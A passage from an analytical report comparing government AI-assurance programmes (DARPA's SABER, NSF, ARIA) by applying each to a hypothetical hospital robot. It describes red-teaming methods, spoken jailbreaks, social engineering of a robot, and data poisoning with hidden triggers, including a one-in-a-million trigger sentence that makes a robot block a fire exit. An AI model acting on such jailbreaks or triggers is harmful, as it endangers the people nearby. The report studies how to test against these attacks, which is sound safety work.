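The "only" and "intended" parts of the question remain largely open. None of the experiments from Southern California and Carnegie Mellon included an attacker or an instruction that the robot should refuse, and none of those papers proves an impossibility result. *Beyond alignment* comes closer to addressing these parts. Its co-author Zachary Ravichandran told Penn Engineering that safeguards must allow for the possibility that even reasonable instructions can lead to harm. But its call for layered safeguards does not establish how well they work. The three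 awards totaled at most $900,000 under SAFRON's limits, so a complete answer was unlikely.

### SABER and attacks under field conditions

In March 2025, DARPA asked for proposals for a programme that does include attackers. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) plans a red team that attacks military vehicles with AI components under realistic conditions. DARPA hopes the Defense Department will then keep such a team as a regular part of testing. The intended targets are autonomous ground and air systems that could be in use within one to three years.

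Researchers have shown many ways to mislead AI models, mostly in laboratories where they had the model's weights and full control of its inputs. An enemy would first have to gain some kind of access. The attack would then have to survive changes in light, weather, distance and viewing angle. The chance that a particular attack works in the field is

$$P(\text{access}) \times P(\text{delivery} \mid \text{access}) \times P(\text{effect} \mid \text{delivery}),$$

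and a laboratory test usually measures only the last factor. If that factor is 90%, but the enemy gains access 30% of the time and then delivers the attack half the time, the attack works in 13.5% of attempts.

DARPA therefore regards laboratory results as an upper bound. That is reasonable for a single attack but not for a whole vehicle, because an enemy can combine methods that laboratories test separately. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says that researchers have not fully explored such combinations.

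SABER covers four kinds of attack: physical changes to the surroundings, inputs designed to mislead a model, intrusion into computers and data, and electronic interference with sensors. The red team may attack any part of the chain from sensors and training data to the finished model, but it receives no passwords or model weights in advance. Every attack has to work through the AI, so taking over a vehicle's steering directly is out of scope. A good result would therefore not show that the vehicle is secure in general.

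Outside research teams develop attack tools, which one contractor combines into a toolkit. Existing government research projects supply the vehicles. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effect. The evaluators are therefore separate from the people who built the vehicles, which was not the case in Assured Autonomy, but they score their own attacks.

The programme lasts 24 months and includes two exercises of nine months each.

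| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |
| Target | Autonomous ground vehicles | Drones with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras and thermal sensors |
| The red team's aim | Slow the vehicle's journey to its goal | Make missions such as reconnaissance or strikes fail more often |

Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to establish a baseline. It then brings in the new tools. Repeating the tests is useful because the exercises also include a working system for retraining the vehicle's models.

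### A score for the attacker

SABER's measure is called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights $\theta$ reflect what matters in the setting. A high score means the attack was damaging, quick and cheap. DARPA expects ARTE to exceed the baseline by 10% in month three of each exercise, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

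Suppose the three weights are equal, and in the baseline test the vehicle keeps 80% of its speed while time and cost are both 0.5. The red team could reach the 40% target by cutting the vehicle's speed to 29% of normal, or by leaving it at 80% and roughly halving the attack's time and cost. Both would count as the same amount of progress, although only the first does more damage to the mission.

ARTE is therefore a poor safety score for a vehicle. A low value could mean that the vehicle is robust or that the red team is unskilled, and a rising value could just mean that the red team is learning. The weights may also change between exercises, so a drone's score may not be comparable with a truck's. DARPA designed the measure to compare attacks, and it is sensible for that purpose.

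The results also depend on the performance measure. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow the vehicle. A vehicle that stops whenever its monitor doubts a camera image would be easy to slow, even if it never hit anything. If speed were the only measure, an attack that made the vehicle hit a pedestrian without slowing down would give $P = 1$, the same as no attack. To use SABER's approach, a hospital would have to count injuries and blocked exits separately from lost time.

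### Published results and the place of foundation models

A January 2026 copy of DARPA's SABER page describes the programme's aims but gives no results, which is unsurprising so early on. If work began in September 2025, four months after proposals were due, the ground exercise would have run from January to September 2026, and the drone exercise would end in June 2027. DARPA expects some of the work to be classified as secret, so part of the evidence may never become public. A lack of published failures would then be weak evidence that the vehicles had coped well.

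SABER's exercises focus on a different kind of model from the one SAFRON studies. DARPA limits SABER primarily to discriminative AI, which interprets data, for example by labelling an object as a truck, rather than generative models, which include language-model planners and most current VLAs. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says that industry is already testing foundation models and language models, but not "classic machine learning" inside battlefield systems. SABER's vehicles may still include foundation models, since a discriminative system can contain one adapted to recognise objects, but neither source says that they do.

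Much of SABER's method would carry over to a robot with a VLA, including testing without advance access and repeating tests in changing weather. The rule that every attack must go through the AI would be harder to apply. On SABER's vehicles, the steering and the AI that interprets the sensors are separate targets. But a robot that takes spoken orders receives both legitimate instructions and jailbreaks through the same microphone, so the red team would need a written statement of the owner's intentions to tell them apart.

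## How the government programmes compare

Government agencies other than DARPA also fund work on assuring AI systems. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly funds university research, has run a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs one called Safeguarded AI. Neither agency set out to study robots with foundation models specifically, but both had to decide what counts as evidence of safety.

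### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened its programme in February 2023 with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It covered any system with a learned component, including robots, medical software and models that others later adapt to many uses. The solicitation, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), required every proposal to do six things:

- name the learned components and explain why they suit the system;
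- state in plain English what safety means for the system from end to end;
- explain why that property is critical;
- list the assumptions about the environment under which it holds;
- provide a technique for establishing how far it holds;
- validate the technique through rigorous simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

These nearly match the parts of an assurance case. "End to end" is the hardest requirement to meet because it covers accidents such as the trolley rolling towards the fire door, which a proof about the checking program does not cover.

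NSF accepts mathematical or empirical evidence of safety. It acknowledges that verifying learned components for every possible input may be impossible, and suggests testing them on data generated systematically from realistic but suitably pessimistic conditions. Its examples of undesirable behaviour include unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions. It excludes research on securing systems against adversaries, so a project on jailbreaking would not have qualified. It also excludes work that improves safety only as a by-product of better task performance, which would probably have ruled out SWAP.

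Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only the larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system, which could be scaled down. According to the GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, 11 projects shared $10.9 million in the first year. One award, Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, lists robotics among its intended uses. NSF has since archived the solicitation, but the longest awards from the second round could run into 2028.

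In February 2025, researchers from the programme met others in Philadelphia to set an agenda for further work. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes four working groups, on defining safety, designing for it, analysing it, and attacks and defences. The last group, whose topic the solicitation had excluded, considered attacks on robot foundation models understudied, especially data poisoning, in which someone alters the training data so that a later signal triggers harmful behaviour.

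The group on definitions distinguished three kinds of safety, based on the system's state, its resistance to adversaries and its effect on people. A robot can satisfy the first two definitions and still seem unsafe to the people around it, as the humanoid in Macau did when it frightened a woman without touching her. The participants agreed that harm also depends on context. Spilling water in a laboratory does less harm than spilling it in the home of somebody who needs assistance.

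### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI started in 2024 with a more ambitious plan. ARIA (2024) proposed using advanced AI to help people build a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would control access to a safety-critical system. The gatekeeper would rely on a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

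The current programme description, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, keeps these ingredients. One kind of specification limits the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. For the corridor robot, it could read

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{robot acts}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{robot does nothing}) + \delta.$$

This allows for the danger of a cluttered corridor too. But suppose clutter injures somebody on one day in 1,000, and clearing it prevents four-fifths of those injuries. With $\delta = 0$, the robot could cause new injuries, for instance by blocking an exit, on up to 0.8 days in 1,000 and still comply. The hospital would need a separate limit for exits.

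AI systems search for a proof, and a small program checks it. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a reliable checker will reject a wrong one regardless of its source. The guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model omits a second exit behind a curtain, for example, a correct proof won't account for it. Ammann therefore includes monitors that compare new observations with the model, much as Assured Autonomy did.

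ARIA has changed its Safeguarded AI programme considerably. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research because general AI models were already gaining the necessary abilities, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It later dropped the second phase of its work on physical applications, for which ARIA (2024) had planned £8.4 million. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress in AI had made cybersecurity more urgent. ARIA dropped the physical applications work before trying the planned demonstrations, so the decision is not evidence that assurance of physical systems had failed.

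No known test case involves a robot. In 2024, ARIA listed control systems for robots in human environments as an application it was considering, and Ammann still lists robotics among possible uses. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received first-phase funding and describes two of their projects, on business processes and the power grid. The known project closest to robotics is a £460,000 study of advanced AI in self-driving systems, which will take place in simulation, according to the University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025). The remaining first-phase projects are harder to trace, so one could involve a robot.

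ARIA's newest projects concern software and hardware security. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), each team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets a declared specification. An independent red team then attacks the component for a week, followed by a final week to review the results and choose the next target. ARIA argues that attacks sent purely as data have a limited number of ways in, which engineers can in principle describe completely. An open environment does not allow such a complete description. The argument also leaves out social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people, and a visitor talking a robot into blocking a door is more like social engineering than a network attack.

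### Six programmes side by side

The table describes each programme by its own aims, with Safeguarded AI in its 2026 form.

| | Assured Autonomy | ANSR | SAFRON | SABER | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System assured | Vehicles with learned components | Drones that combine networks and rules | Robots with foundation models | Military ground vehicles and drones with AI | Any system with a learned component | Security-critical software and hardware |
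| Definition of safety | Stated requirements hold, or a backup takes over | Robust, predictable and backed by an assurance framework | The robot behaves "only as directed and intended" | None; measures performance under attack | An end-to-end property that each project states | Behaviour stays within a declared specification |
| Evidence accepted | Conditional proofs, monitors, simulation, vehicle trials | Assurance evidence of several kinds, simulation, live exercises | Proofs, probabilistic assurances, impossibility results, experiments | Attacks in field exercises | Mathematical or empirical evidence, with validation | Machine-checked proofs, then attacks |
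| Who evaluates | Organisations that supplied the vehicles | A separate laboratory | Each project | A government team that scores its own attacks | Each project | One independent red team |
| Numerical threshold | Illustrative figures only | Performance loss below 5% | Set by each project | Attack score 40% above baseline by month nine | Set by each project, where it uses one | Depends on each team's specification |
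| Openness of environment | Known missions, changing conditions | City search with altered scenes | Open | Outdoor exercises with set missions | Unpredictable, within stated assumptions | Mostly closed: data that reaches the component |
| Published results | First-phase demonstrations without failure rates; some later research | Papers by participants; no known programme score | Four known papers from three awards | None known | Workshop report; no known common score | None known from the cybersecurity tests |

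SAFRON is the only one of the six programmes that focuses on robots with foundation models in open environments, but it has no common test or independent evaluator. Three of DARPA's programmes run or plan exercises with real vehicles or drones, but their missions are narrower.

The gaps in the last row have different explanations. ARIA's security projects were due to start on 1 September 2026, so their first eight-week cycle would end in late October. DARPA expects to classify part of SABER's work. For ANSR and the later phases of Assured Autonomy, outsiders cannot tell from the lack of published scores whether the systems did well or badly. NSF requires its projects to submit a final report for the general public, which it posts unedited, so more should appear as those awards end.

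### The corridor robot under six evaluations

Nobody designed these evaluations for a hospital robot, so a poor fit is not a fault in the programme. But applying all six to the same robot shows that "passed" means little unless the evaluation is named.

In Assured Autonomy's tests, engineers would blur the camera image or roll a trolley into the robot's path, then record whether a monitor detected the disturbance and what the backup did. A pass would mean the robot handled those disturbances. If the backup response is to stop, someone would also have to check where the robot stops, which mattered less for an aircraft on an empty taxiway.

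For ANSR, an evaluator would change the objects, lighting and layout and compare the results. Suppose the robot clears the corridor correctly in 90% of ordinary jobs. If the 5% loss limit is taken as a ratio, the robot would have to succeed in more than 85.5% of the altered jobs. At 200 jobs a day, failures could rise from 20 to almost 29. As with a conformal guarantee, the limit applies to an average, so the robot could meet it while failing every job with an oxygen cylinder, provided that cylinders appeared in fewer than 5% of the altered scenes and the robot did no worse in the others.

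SAFRON would let each project choose what to measure. One team might measure how early a detector flags a failed grasp. Another might prove that a particular safeguard is impossible, which DARPA would count as a success even though the hospital could not have that safeguard.

SABER's red team might tape a "storeroom" sign to the stairwell door, then measure how many jobs the robot still completed, how long the attack took and what it cost. A successful attack would score well because tape is cheap. The 40% target is for the attackers to meet, and SABER defines no passing result for the robot. The hospital could use the list of successful attacks to decide what to fix.

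Under NSF's rules, the project team would write down a claim, such as "the robot never leaves an object within one metre of a fire door", and the assumptions behind it. Larger projects would also have to include experiments on a real robot, though not necessarily in a hospital. A pass would support the claim under those assumptions, but it would not show whether a visitor could deliberately make the robot break the rule.

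ARIA's current teams would probably work only on the checking program. They could prove that no command reaches the motors without passing the check, and the red team would look for a way around the check through the hospital's network. This guarantee would be valuable because every guardrail depends on it, but it would not establish that the scene map is right or that the rules cover a chair as well as the robot.

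### Who sets the threshold and who runs the test

When an agency sets a threshold in advance, a team can't choose a number that it already expects to reach. ANSR's 5% target is useful for this reason. But a single number for many systems may be chosen because it is convenient to measure. None of the numbers DARPA set in advance for ANSR and SABER is a rate of harm. A hospital would more likely ask for a limit such as no more than one blocked exit a year. At 200 jobs a day, that is one in 73,000 jobs. By the $3/n$ rule, the robot would need to complete about 219,000 jobs without blocking an exit to support the claim with 95% confidence, which would take three years.

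SAFRON and NSF let each project propose its own measures, which avoids holding them all to one badly chosen number. That makes sense when one project studies medical software and another studies a robot arm. But it also makes results hard to compare, and a project can meet a target that no hospital would accept.

Who runs the test probably matters more than who sets the numerical target. The RoboSafe developers reported much better results than Wang and colleagues did. Different set-ups may explain part of the gap, but a buyer who had seen only the developers' results would still have been badly misled.

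Evaluators can be independent of the builders and still have an interest in the result. SABER's red team scores its own attacks, so it has a reason to rate them highly. ARIA bars organisations from attacking components they built. ARIA's red team can watch the builders at work, while SABER's gets no passwords or model weights in advance. ARIA's arrangement should expose flaws faster, but SABER's gives a better idea of what an outsider could do.

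A week without a successful attack proves less than it may seem. Let $f$ be the probability, before the test, that the component has a serious flaw, and $d$ the chance that the red team finds such a flaw if it exists. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw becomes

$$\frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d) + (1-f)}.$$

With $f = 50\%$, a team that finds 60% of flaws would reduce the probability to 29%, while one that finds only 10% would reduce it to 47%. An agency could estimate $d$, the share of flaws a team finds, by planting known flaws and counting how many the red team detects. The time available also affects this share. ARIA planned for three to six teams and now reports eight security projects, so its red team may have more systems to attack in the same week.

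Independent testing is also expensive. ARIA set aside £2–3 million for the red team alone, many times the largest SAFRON award. A $300,000 study can't fund a red team like that, though another research group could repeat the study's main experiment for much less.

### Average performance and resistance to attack

ANSR's target limits a drop in average performance, while SABER looks for conditions that make a system fail. Write $r(l)$ for the chance that instruction $l$ leads the robot to do harm. In ordinary use, the average risk per instruction is

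$$\sum_l P(l)\, r(l),$$

where $P(l)$ is how often people give that instruction. An attacker who can choose from a set $A$ faces no such average and can aim for

$$\max_{l \in A} r(l).$$

Suppose one sentence in a million always makes the robot block the fire exit, and all the others are safe. The average risk is one in a million, which few hospitals would object to, but a visitor who knows the sentence can make the robot block the exit every time. More ordinary trials would hardly help, because testers would need about three million random instructions for a 95% chance of finding the sentence.

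Conversely, a robot may resist every known jailbreak and still drop something every day, so SABER's evidence can't replace evidence from ANSR or NSF. Participants in the workshop that Alur and colleagues describe worried that exaggerating worst cases could make systems overly cautious and therefore less safe, as when a robot stops in front of an exit.

Neither kind of test fully covers data poisoning. A robot whose training data contained a hidden trigger would behave normally in ANSR's altered scenes unless one of them happened to include the trigger. SABER's rules allow attacks on training data, but its exercises mainly concern models that interpret sensor data. None of the six programmes is known to have tested a robot foundation model for such a trigger.

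### Small grants or a common test

Small grants suit questions that nobody yet knows how to test. They are also cheap, with the three known SAFRON awards together costing less than a twentieth of ANSR's 2025 budget. A common test chosen too early might also have rewarded the wrong thing. RoboArena's results suggest that small sets of fixed tasks can do this.

The disadvantage is that the results are hard to compare or combine. SAFECAST, SWAP and the rewording system were all tested on Franka arms with closely related VLAs, but on different tasks and with different measures. The papers don't show which of them would prevent the most accidents, or whether they would work together. A shared test would have been fairly easy to arrange for these three.

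Alur and colleagues call for benchmarks of this sort. They suggest agreeing on a typical architecture for a model and the system it controls, and building simulators that groups without a robot could use. They also want the benchmarks to change over time. ARIA's eight-week cycles are one way to do this, since the red team stays the same while the targets get harder, but the changing targets make a team's later results difficult to compare with its earlier ones.

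The best arrangement is probably to keep the small grants and add a modest common test for any project that claims to make a robot safer. Each team would still choose its own main experiment, but would also run its method on a shared set of ordinary jobs, ambiguous instructions and jailbreaks, some of which the evaluator would keep secret until the day of the test. Laboratories with Franka arms, such as those in RoboArena, could run the physical tests. Other agencies and hospitals would benefit only if the funder published the scores, including those of the methods that failed.
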